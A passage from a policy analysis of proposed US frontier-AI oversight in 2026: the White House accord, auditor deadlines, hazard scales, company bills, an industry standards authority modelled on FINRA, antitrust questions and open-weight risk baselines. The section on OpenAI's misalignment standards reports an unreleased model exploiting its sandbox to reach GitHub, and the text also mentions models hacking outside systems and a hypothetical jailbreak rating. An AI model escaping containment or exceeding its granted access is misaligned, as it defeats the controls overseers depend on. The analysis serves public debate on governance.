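3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
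4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Large public companies check their accounts in much this way, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside accounting firm and an audit committee. However, accountants compare the books with standards that the company did not write, and in the United States a separate oversight board inspects the accounting firms. The accord's four layers include neither standards written by someone other than the AI developer nor a body that inspects the outside auditors.

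The internal team may have the hardest task. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, people at OpenAI noticed the danger but could not make anyone act. The board committee could help if its members hear about the warnings and are willing to overrule the executives.

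The accord creates no legal duties. Trump compared it to a constitution, called it "morally binding", and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. Amodei called the accord "a start", but Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu took to mean that Sacks considered the job done.

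Trump also set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that adopted its charter in October, according to Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force, which has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) indicates that officials also expect it to hold back regulation.

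### Auditors before standards

The accord gave no dates. On 3 December the task force met the six companies and agreed some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out from the White House's statement:

| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own safety monitoring team | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
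| Say publicly how and when it will introduce technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members meet and review whether it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as setting a January deadline for "minimum internal standards for internal controls". The word "internal" suggests that each company will write its own. The companies also agreed in September to meet regularly and establish standards and best practices together. Either way, companies write the standards. The task force can ask for changes, but the accord gives it no power to require them.

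A minimum standard that each company sets for itself may offer little protection. Suppose one developer requires an engineer to investigate within an hour any sign that a model has left its test environment, and another allows a week. An auditor who checked only whether each company followed its own rule could pass them both, even though a model can do a great deal of damage in a week.

The order of the deadlines adds to the difficulty, because the companies must hire auditors a month before they must have standards to audit against. An auditor hired early could help write better standards, but it would then be judging its own advice for a client that chose it and could replace it. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. It is therefore easy to check whether a company has hired an auditor by the agreed date, but much harder to check whether its models have become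 safer.

At the December meeting, the companies and officials also jointly "reiterated the government's assessment" that recent discoveries by AI companies in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps digital messages and payments secure, "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". This judgment may well be correct, but the quoted wording gives no baseline or level on a severity scale, and some of the companies that endorsed it had an interest in reassuring people about their own models' discoveries.

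### A hazard scale written by federal agencies

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short policy document from November, objects that "companies are deciding for themselves which models are dangerous" and how much protection is enough. It proposes instead that "the government defines the hazard, independent examiners verify the safeguards", and companies that hide known risks face consequences. The document names no sponsor, so readers cannot weigh its drafters' interests as they can weigh Anthropic's or Microsoft's.

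NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence, national security and health agencies would jointly set AI hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test them against real incidents and publish them within six months, with a plan for putting them into practice.

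The proposal draws on two existing scales. The Energy Department sorts nuclear facilities by whether an accident could cause harm beyond the site, across the site or only close to the material. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses four biosafety levels. Level 1 is for microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill, and level 4 is for dangerous ones that often have no vaccine or treatment. In both systems, a facility's category determines the protections it needs.

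Nuclear categories depend largely on the type and quantity of radioactive material in the building, which inspectors can measure. They cannot measure an AI model's abilities as directly, because testers have to draw those out with the right prompts and tools. A model that fails a test in March may pass it in May because someone has found a better way to use it. To help with this, the agencies could test the levels against real incidents, for example by checking whether the draft scale would have required strong enough containment for the models that hacked outside companies in the summer.

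The two older scales also differ from developers' measures in that they rate a hazard regardless of what is available elsewhere. A kilogram of plutonium is just as hazardous if the laboratory next door has two kilograms, whereas a jailbreak's rating on Anthropic's draft scale falls to zero once other tools offer the same help. If the agencies followed the nuclear example, a model that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen would keep its rating whatever competitors released. Two developers could no longer excuse their own models by pointing to each other's. But the agencies might also impose expensive safeguards on a commercial model even if anyone could download an equally capable one. The document leaves open which approach to use, a choice that may matter more than the number of levels.

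Federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models and review safeguards during development. They would have full access to facilities and models, so they would not have to rely on company goodwill, a reliance that limits CAISI. The drafters cite the examiners at large banks and nuclear plants, and the Pentagon staff stationed in contractors' factories. Examiners could deal only with national security, not with content moderation or business decisions.

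The document sets out separate rules for AI that the military and intelligence agencies use in high-risk missions. Suppliers would have to document risks, submit to independent testing before deployment and tell the government about known limitations and serious incidents. Companies that knowingly concealed serious risks or recklessly ignored warning signs could face civil liability. The government would have a strong position here even without a new regulator, because it is the customer.

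### What campaigners and senators asked for

Twenty organisations had made a similar demand in a letter to the Senate's leaders on 16 September, two weeks before the accord. They included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies. They asked Congress to let "the government, not AI companies" write the safety standards for advanced AI, and to make those standards binding. They also called for mandatory independent audits and more internal and external examination of models before deployment.

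The signatories did not say which agency should write the standards, how it should measure danger or who should revise the result. Leaving these questions open probably made it easier for such different groups to agree, but most of the work remains to be done. Some signatories also have a professional interest in the outcome. FAR.AI, for example, tests models for leading developers and could expect more work if testing became compulsory. That interest does not make its view wrong, and it tests models closely enough to know how much companies leave out.

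Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published her own framework on 7 October. The committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) describes six principles for dealing with catastrophic risks and other harms from AI. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) emphasises the role of federal testing. Chaudhry's proposed act goes further and would require independent safety testing before anyone used or deployed systems that could enable cyberattacks, help build chemical and biological weapons or evade human control. It would also ban the most dangerous systems.

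These proposals also raise the question of whether federal rules should override state laws. The coalition wanted federal rules to be a minimum that states could add to. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a response to Cantwell from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that a federal framework is worthwhile only if it overrides state laws, because a patchwork of rules is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". A single national standard would cost less to follow, which would help small developers most. But a mistake in the standard, or a concession to one company, would apply everywhere, with no stricter state law to limit the damage.

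### Anthropic's draft bill and Amodei's plan

Anthropic's draft federal bill would let the government stop a model, but only in extreme cases. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the draft was confidential until Politico obtained it, and quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying it included "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, the bill would in effect make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop an AI model.

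Anthropic's draft sets thresholds of $1 billion in damage or 50 casualties, which match California's definition of a catastrophic risk. California uses these thresholds to determine which dangers a company must plan for, whereas the draft would let the government intervene only when a danger meets them.

The risk must also be imminent. If testers found that a model could guide an amateur through six months of laboratory work towards a lethal virus, it would be foreseeable that the virus could easily kill more than 50 people. But a developer's lawyers could argue that the risk was not imminent until somebody started the work. Under a hazard scale, the same finding would trigger stronger safeguards immediately. A strict test for emergency orders would be much less worrying if another part of the law required ordinary safeguards well before an emergency.

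Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that critics called the draft autocratic and accused technology companies of dictating acceptable body counts. Any law that reserves a power for catastrophes has to define a catastrophe, and California legislators had chosen the same figures without giving companies a veto. The critics have a better case about who benefits, because Anthropic wrote a test that would probably have kept its own product on sale. If that test had governed the June 2026 order, Lutnick would have struggled to meet it, because Anthropic's comparisons suggested that Amazon's jailbreak found only flaws that weaker models could also find.

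Anthropic also had a lot of money at stake. Basu cites a Reuters report on the company's leaked prospectus for selling shares to the public, which laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Anthropic also warned investors in the prospectus that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company in that position has reason to want protection from sudden shutdowns, and may also sincerely want the government to be able to stop a dangerous model.

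In November, Amodei asked for broader government powers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the leading laboratories and government power to block risky training. Officials could then act while a company was still training a model, long before a catastrophe became imminent. Amodei also suggested that a developer with a much stronger new model should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one, but he opposed a general pause.

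### Microsoft's proposal for shared work under government authority

Microsoft, which had not signed the accord, published its own plan, *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), in December. It proposes evaluation by the developer, by qualified third parties and, for the most serious risks, by the government. For the most advanced models, government testing "should be required before release". Officials would use the results to decide which models developers may release and with what safeguards.

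Governments would establish "safety and robustness standards". Microsoft wants them to "build on the standards and practices already emerging across industry" and to bring in industry's expertise from the start, "while retaining authority over requirements, oversight, and consequential decisions". No other proposal states as clearly how developers and officials might share the drafting.

Developers would still have a good deal of influence. An agency that starts from an industry document inherits that document's baseline and list of harms, and officials would need time and expertise to notice what it left out. Formal authority is worth more if the agency can also run its own tests and reject the industry's draft. Microsoft calls for governments to invest in the people, secure facilities and research needed for this.

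Congress would also give officials powers in advance, in case a capability became too dangerous for companies to control alone. Officials could first demand more information or testing, then attach conditions to a model's use, and finally restrict access to computing power or allow "stronger public control". These steps would let officials respond to a moderate risk less drastically than Lutnick's order did, which took a product away from every customer.

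Microsoft has a stake in the details of the plan. It wants suppliers of very large amounts of computing power to check their customers' identities, and it is one of the largest such suppliers. It could spread the cost of those checks over far more customers than a small cloud company could. But mandatory testing could delay models that Microsoft sells through its cloud, so the plan would impose costs on its business too.

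The main texts divide the work as follows:

| Proposal | Who defines the danger | Who checks the models or safeguards | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The companies | Internal teams and auditors that the companies hire | Nothing it could not do before |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Federal agencies and national laboratories | Federal examiners inside the companies | Require the safeguards for each hazard level |
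| Coalition letter | The government | Independent evaluators and auditors | Enforce binding standards |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Congress, using figures that Anthropic proposed | The Commerce Department, when deciding whether to intervene | Block a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Microsoft's paper | Governments, building on industry practice | Developers, third parties and governments | Require testing before release and impose graduated limits |

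### Whether mandatory rules would be regulatory capture

Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He had made the same accusation against Anthropic a year earlier. The charge deserves serious consideration because risk assessments, outside tests and resident evaluators are fixed costs, which would burden small developers most unless the law exempted them with a revenue limit like California's.

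The proposed waiting period would put leading developers at a disadvantage. A developer four months ahead of its nearest rival could lose up to three months of that lead if it had to wait 90 days before using its new model for research and the rival's weaker model did not trigger the rule. A company that wanted only to protect its position would be unlikely to propose this, unless it expected to be behind or thought the rule would never pass.

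Sacks's preference for the accord is consistent with Stigler's theory. A company needs the state's power to keep competitors out of a market, and a voluntary accord does not provide that power. The six large companies' promise to hire auditors does not require newcomers to hire them. But rules that are too weak can also benefit an industry and harm the public, and most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed in 2024 worried more about weak rules than about barriers to competitors. If Congress decides that the accord makes a law unnecessary, the six companies will have kept control of their own standards while giving up little.

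### Whether officials would judge better

The strongest evidence against leaving the judgment to officials comes from June. CEPA's commentator, Elly Rostoum, writes that the government reviewed and cleared a model before launch, then disabled it within 24 hours of a complaint from another company. Anthropic was also in litigation with the administration over a separate dispute. Rostoum sees a pattern in which officials increase the pressure each time the company refuses a request.

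CAISI could not easily have protected Anthropic from the June order, because it belongs to the Commerce Department and its researchers work for the secretary who signed the order. The November hazard-scale proposal would spread the work over several agencies, which would make it harder for one official to change a rating alone. The proposal would also confine examiners to national security, but that limit offers less protection than it seems to, because national security was the stated reason for the June order. A hostile administration could use examiners' full access to a company's models and buildings against that company.

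Published hazard levels would still restrain officials more than the present system does. If agencies had placed Fable 5 at a particular level in May and Lutnick had treated it as far more dangerous in June, Congress and the courts could have asked what had changed. The accord provides no similar check because it does not require a company's internal standards to match the criteria officials use to restrict a model.

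Doubts about officials' expertise apply more to some risks than to others. The Energy Department's laboratories hold information about nuclear weapons that no AI company may lawfully possess, and Microsoft accepts that government expertise and sensitive data are especially valuable for testing the most advanced models. Developers usually know more than officials about how to get the best performance out of a model and what its safeguards miss. Government scientists could therefore largely set a hazard level for nuclear weapons, while one for loss of control would depend heavily on companies' records of their own models' behavior.

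The November document does not explain how the agencies would hire enough people. Its answer to doubters is that America has the power to do hard things and needs the courage, but the agencies would also need money to compete with private firms for specialists. The document gives the agencies six months to publish the levels and sets no schedule for revising them. Fable 5 was shut down three days after its general release and was back on sale, with a new safeguard, less than three weeks later. An agency that took a year to revise a hazard level would still be using the old one several models later, and would probably have to ask the developers what had changed.

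## The plan for an industry-funded Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up their own body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to write standards for testing advanced AI. In late September 2026 they hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, and were still considering candidates for chief executive. Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers and is funded by them. A government agency supervises FINRA, but under the reported plan no agency would supervise the new authority.

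### Hassabis's proposal

AI executives had already offered to share oversight with governments at the G7 summit in June. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting the offer, provided that civil society took part and governments could enforce the results. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a more specific plan. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed that the United States create a standards body, which would work as follows:

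1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and a threshold. A model that reaches the threshold is "Frontier-class", and its developer is a "Frontier Lab".
2. The developer voluntarily submits the model up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests the model, together with federal agencies and national laboratories where national security is involved.
4. After release, the developer works with the body to fix any critical vulnerabilities.
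5. Once the tests have proved reliable, a frontier model must pass them before its developer can release it in the United States.

The tests would cover hacking, biology and other high-risk subjects. Testers would also look for deception and attempts by a model to get around its own safeguards. The body would revise the tests perhaps every quarter and drop any that had become too easy. Developers would help design the tests at first. Later the body would write tests that no developer had seen, because a company that knows the questions can train its model to answer them. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

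Hassabis wanted a board that included independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) adds that independent members would form the majority and that Hassabis hoped to have the body running before the end of the year. Hassabis' essay does not specify who would appoint the independent members. If the companies did, they could choose experts who already agreed with them.

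Models below the threshold would be exempt, including most of those from start-ups and universities. But because the threshold would be based on a benchmark rather than income, a company with revenue of $50 million that built an excellent model would cross it just as Google would. California's revenue limit would exempt the same company from writing a framework. The effect on such a company would depend largely on who paid for the tests. Hassabis's threshold could also cover foreign and open-weight models.

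### From a White House draft to a private plan

The idea quickly won support. In *A FINRA for AI?*, Kahn (2026) names Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among its backers and reports that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, preferred it to direct government regulation. Kahn also cites a Bloomberg report that the White House was considering such a body under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that supervises FINRA. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the proposal.

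The White House plan then stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The companies had wanted federal oversight but decided to go ahead without it.

The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that the companies began their discussions before 12 September, when Dario Amodei publicly urged AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on Hassabis's idea. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported the plan for a body without government oversight, citing people familiar with the matter.

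The authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Stan notes that its enforcement powers remain undefined. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构* (2026), a machine-written summary on a Chinese financial site, adds that the authority would turn developers' voluntary safety commitments into specific standards of practice. It reports that the working group had not decided whether the authority would test models itself, as CAISI does now. It also reports that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming chief executive. Krishnan advised the White House on AI until June 2026 and was previously a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. These details need better confirmation. Neither article explains how the founders would divide the cost, which other companies could join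 or who would choose the board.

The authority's power to certify auditors could matter a good deal. The White House accord requires six companies to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, probably before the authority has set qualifications for them. The authority would then have to judge auditors its own founders had already hired.

### How FINRA works

FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokers, licenses the people who sell securities, watches the markets for manipulation and insider trading, and resolves disputes. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes it as a private non-profit funded by its members' fees. Its power comes from the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join such an association, so a broker that dislikes FINRA's rules can't just leave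 and keep trading.

FINRA can't usually change those rules by itself either. Its board approves a draft and files it with the SEC, which publishes it for comment. The SEC then decides whether the rule fits the aims of the act, which include protecting investors and avoiding unnecessary burdens on competition. Some changes, such as new fees, can take effect as soon as FINRA files them, but the SEC can suspend them. The SEC can also amend FINRA's rules on its own initiative.

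Governors who represent the public must outnumber those from the industry on FINRA's board. FINRA also reserves some of the industry seats for small firms, which elect their own representatives. Fees depend partly on a firm's revenue, how many licensed staff it has and how much it trades, so a large bank pays far more than a small brokerage.

If FINRA's staff believe that a firm has broken a rule, they can bring a case before a hearing panel, which can fine, suspend or expel the firm. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. Expulsion usually puts a brokerage out of business because membership is compulsory. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The judges doubted that a private body could lawfully hold that power alone.

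| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Standards Authority, as reported in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | Compulsory for almost all brokers | Voluntary at first, then a condition of US release | Three founders; terms for others unknown |
| Public supervisor | SEC | Federal oversight | None |
| Approval of rules | SEC, usually after public comment | Not specified | No outside approval reported |
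| Board | More public than industry governors | Independent majority | Unknown |
| Funding | Fees from members | Mostly industry | Division of costs unknown |
| Checks | Inspects firms and monitors trading | Tests models | May test models or leave this to others |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension or expulsion | Eventually, no US release for a model that fails | Undefined |

### What the authority would lack without a public regulator

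A developer whose model failed the authority's test could resign from the authority and release the model the next day. It might lose some customers, but it would break no law. The founders could use contracts to discourage members from leaving. Google, for instance, sells other developers' models through its cloud service and could refuse to carry any that lacked the authority's approval. That would give developers a stronger reason to meet the standard, but it would also let one developer help decide whether its competitors reached customers.

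A competitor would have few ways to challenge an unfair rule. Suppose the authority set a threshold that covered a small company's new model but exempted a founding company's cheaper one. Under FINRA's system, the small company could object during the comment period, and the SEC could reject the threshold as an unnecessary burden on competition. Under the proposed plan, the small company would have to persuade the authority's own board.

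The authority would also have to protect secret findings. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's former chief AI officer, Elham Tabassi, NIST's former chief AI adviser, and Kat Duffy point out in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that no FINRA inspection has ever produced information that was itself a national security asset. A body that tested unreleased models from every leading developer would soon learn things that enemies wanted to know, and would become a major target for spies. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy want three levels of disclosure from the start: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer and classified details of dangerous capabilities. A private authority could manage the first two alone but would need the government's cooperation for the third.

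Public supervision does not guarantee strict enforcement. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the firms that fund it over small investors, according to Kahn. FINRA's former enforcement chief Brad Bennett has argued that its fines are so low that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it labelled none. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms on securities cases and so has an interest in finding misconduct, thought at least 13 deserved the label. If FINRA is too lenient even with the SEC supervising it, a similar body with no supervisor is likely to be more lenient still.

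A private body would not have protected Anthropic in June, although the body's founders might cite that episode to argue that government supervision brings its own risks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could still have imposed export controls on a model that had passed all of the body's tests.

### Antitrust law

Leading developers compete partly on how soon they can release a better model. An agreement that none of them will release one until it passes a shared test would affect when their products reach the market. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Customers could lose out if the agreement delayed better products or kept out a cheaper competitor.

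Courts usually tolerate shared standards when the benefits outweigh the harm to competition, but companies can abuse them. In 1980, makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring in buildings, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of the National Electrical Code, a privately written code that many state and local governments copied into law. Opponents of a proposal to allow plastic argued that it was a fire hazard. The steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting, where the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to exempt the companies' actions from antitrust law.

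A sincere concern for safety is not a complete defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. Hassabis's coordinated slowdown comes closest to this case, because its main justification is that competition is pushing developers to move too fast to be safe. Lawyers could distinguish the two because the engineers banned price competition altogether, while a testing rule might delay only models that posed a specific danger.

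Government supervision can protect an agreement that would otherwise be illegal. In 1975 the Supreme Court allowed members of the New York Stock Exchange to fix their commission rates because Congress had given the SEC power to review those rates. The Standards Authority could not use that argument if no agency had power over its rules. A 2004 law gives standards bodies some protection from large damages if they follow open and balanced procedures, but the companies taking part do not get that protection.

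The founders could reduce the risk by having independent staff publish the tests, score each model separately and keep companies' prices and launch dates confidential. Each developer would then decide alone whether to release its model, which would be easier to defend in court than a joint decision. But this would protect the public less, since a developer could release a model that had failed the tests.

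### The "cartel" charge and the case for industry money

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes his blog post of 13 September. Gomez agreed that AI needed guardrails, but questioned who should write them, who could take part and "whose interests the rules are protecting".

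Strictly, a cartel fixes prices or restricts supply. Nothing reported about the talks involves prices, but a coordinated slowdown would restrict supply, whatever its purpose. Gomez has a commercial interest too, since Cohere might have to change more than its larger competitors to meet a strict common standard. Its safety framework scored lowest of the twelve that SaferAI graded. His question about participation is still a good one, and the founders could answer part of it by giving smaller developers seats and votes, as FINRA does with small brokerages. Meta, another large developer, is not among the three founders either.

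Hassabis argues for industry funding because testing frontier models is expensive. It takes a lot of computing power and specialists whom AI companies also want to hire. The government has struggled to provide a stable alternative. Kahn reports that CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and that the administration had replaced its original choice for the job because he once worked for Anthropic. A well-funded private body could start work while Congress was still debating a law.

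However, companies can pay for a body without controlling it. New York already charges large developers for its AI office, while state officials write the office's rules. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models, is part of the government. Testing on this scale may require money from industry, but that is a weak argument for letting the companies that pay choose the standards.

Nguyen and colleagues propose dividing the costs by type of work. Only money from outside the industry would fund the work of defining "safe" and "tested". AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment, and independent organisations would carry out the evaluations. Companies would also have to commit both funding and model access for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either after a bad result. This would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, though the evaluators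 would still depend on companies for access when the agreements came up for renewal.

Other critics think a voluntary body is inadequate even with a good board. Yoshua Bengio, who helped lead the drafting of the European code, understood the pragmatic case for starting with voluntary tests but wanted independent audits and a clear plan for making the tests mandatory. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a government authority to have the final say. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) objects that executives and officials are making these decisions in private, without political accountability. A board of computer scientists would do little to meet that objection, because voters could not remove its members.

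### OpenAI's proposed standards for misalignment

While the three companies planned their authority, OpenAI also proposed international standards for cases in which a model acts against its developer's or user's intentions. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, calls for common measurements and protocols for reporting incidents. According to Curi (2026), in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways*, the standards would cover how to classify, track, report and respond to alignment problems, both in tests before a model's release and in the real world. Curi mentions no severity levels like the five on Anthropic's jailbreak scale.

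Governments would need levels of this kind to use the standards. That weekend, Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, had discussed a system in which each country would notify the other of AI incidents that reached the level of a national security risk, and someone would have to define that level.

One of OpenAI's own incidents shows why this is hard. Kahn describes an unreleased model that was instructed to post the result of an experiment on the code-sharing site GitHub, but was running in an environment that blocked access to the wider internet. The model spent an hour finding and exploiting flaws in that environment, reached GitHub and posted the result. A scale based on actual harm would rate this near the bottom, since the model only published a result, while one based on what the model was able and willing to do might rate it near the top. OpenAI paused the model's deployment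 and built new safeguards, so it evidently took the incident seriously. But a company whose models cause such incidents would benefit from a scale that counted only the damage.

OpenAI wants national AI safety institutes to help set the standards through CAISI, a US government agency. It proposed this central role for CAISI three days before news broke that it was planning an authority without government oversight. The two plans could fit together if CAISI agreed definitions with other countries and the authority applied them to American companies. In a separate policy statement, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules, arguing that voluntary commitments are not enough. It also helped to found the Appia Foundation, which will turn international standards into practical assessments, according to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*.

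On 30 November OpenAI proposed that developers agree on a series of capability thresholds and stop at each one until they could show that their safeguards were adequate. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) explains that the first check would assess how well people can monitor a model. To judge when a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. It has not specified the first threshold or what evidence would pass the monitoring check. Developers would also have to agree on a shared test text, because a model usually scores better on writing that resembles its training data.

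## Open-weight models as the baseline for measuring risk

Anthropic's jailbreak scale and most company frameworks compare a model with what people can already do without it. Increasingly, that baseline is the best model anyone can download. An open-weight release by a Chinese company can therefore change how an American developer rates a flaw in its own product.

### Marginal risk

The reasoning for measuring AI risk against a baseline came from a debate over whether open-weight models were dangerous. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) defined marginal risk as the additional risk that these models create compared with existing technology, closed models or some other reference point. For example, an open-weight model might give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but the same information was already on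 the internet. A study that reported only what information the model could provide would therefore not show that the model had made anyone less safe.

They proposed six steps for assessing any particular misuse:

1. Name the threat, who would carry it out and what resources they have.
2. Establish how much risk exists without open-weight models.
3. Establish what defences exist.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk.
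5. Consider how easily people could defend themselves against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues found that six of the seven earlier studies they examined were incomplete. They then applied the method to two threats. They judged that automated searches for software flaws posed a low marginal risk, since attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. They judged the marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people to be considerable, because the models made such images much easier to produce and developers could not enforce any limits. Several of the paper's contributors worked for organisations that release or host open-weight models, such as Meta and Hugging Face, but the method's results did not always favour them.

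The low rating for software flaws depended on three assumptions: that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, that they would invest in using them, and that improving models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. By 2026, models had become so much better at hacking that the last assumption looked doubtful.

Closed developers have since begun to use open-weight models as a baseline for their own. In 2024, people asked what risk open-weight models added to everything else. In June 2026, Anthropic defended Fable 5 partly by showing that the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could reproduce Amazon's findings. Anthropic's jailbreak scale uses the same logic but only part of the 2024 method, since none of its four axes covers how well potential victims can defend themselves.

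### One jailbreak at three dates

Mythos 5 came out in June 2026. In November, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which performed about as well on three simulated networks built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Imagine a jailbreak that removes the extra safeguards separating Fable 5 from Mythos 5 and lets an attacker use Fable 5 to break into networks like AISI's. The scores below are invented, and assume that a reviewer sees the technique for the first time on each date:

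| Date | What attackers can get without the jailbreak | Capability gain | Rating on Anthropic's scale | Rating with the baseline fixed at June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Nothing as capable | 4 | CJS-3 | CJS-3 |
| October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, released but without its weights | 0 if the reviewer counts it | CJS-0 or higher | CJS-3 |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, free to download | 0 | CJS-0 | CJS-3 |

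Fable 5 and the jailbreak are the same in all three rows. The rating falls because an attacker in November has little reason to use the jailbreak. Anthropic could notice the attack and close the attacker's account, but nobody can cut off a copy of Kimi running on the attacker's own machines.

The October row is harder to justify. Before Moonshot released the weights, it could watch for misuse and ban users. Anthropic's baseline includes "comparable publicly deployed resources", which seems to cover commercial services as well as downloads. A reviewer could therefore give the lowest rating a month before attackers could download a permanent copy of the weights.

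Even in November, whether the capability gain is zero depends on the task. Neither model finished AISI's hardest network, and three networks are a small sample. If the jailbreak also unlocked a task that Fable 5 did better than Kimi, the gain on that task would be above zero.

### How long the gap lasts

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on an index of general ability. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, a score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 points and was 177 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when its weights came out, but the gap grows daily until a better open-weight model appears. Raschka counted only models that the public can use, so the gap may be longer when measured against the models companies have in their laboratories.

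Open-weight models also appear to lag further behind closed models in hacking than in general ability. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used an index of hacking ability from the research group Epoch AI. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months before. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates that result to 16 October. For general ability, Epoch AI had estimated an average gap of four months since January.

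AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, put the gap in hacking at four to seven months. It had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The later result for Kimi K3.1 Pro implies about five months. The gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison on 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, possibly because developers trained their models on the public questions, deliberately or not.

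A reviewer who used Raschka's three-month figure to rate a hacking jailbreak could easily assume, wrongly, that open-weight models had caught up.

### What a rival's release lets a developer do

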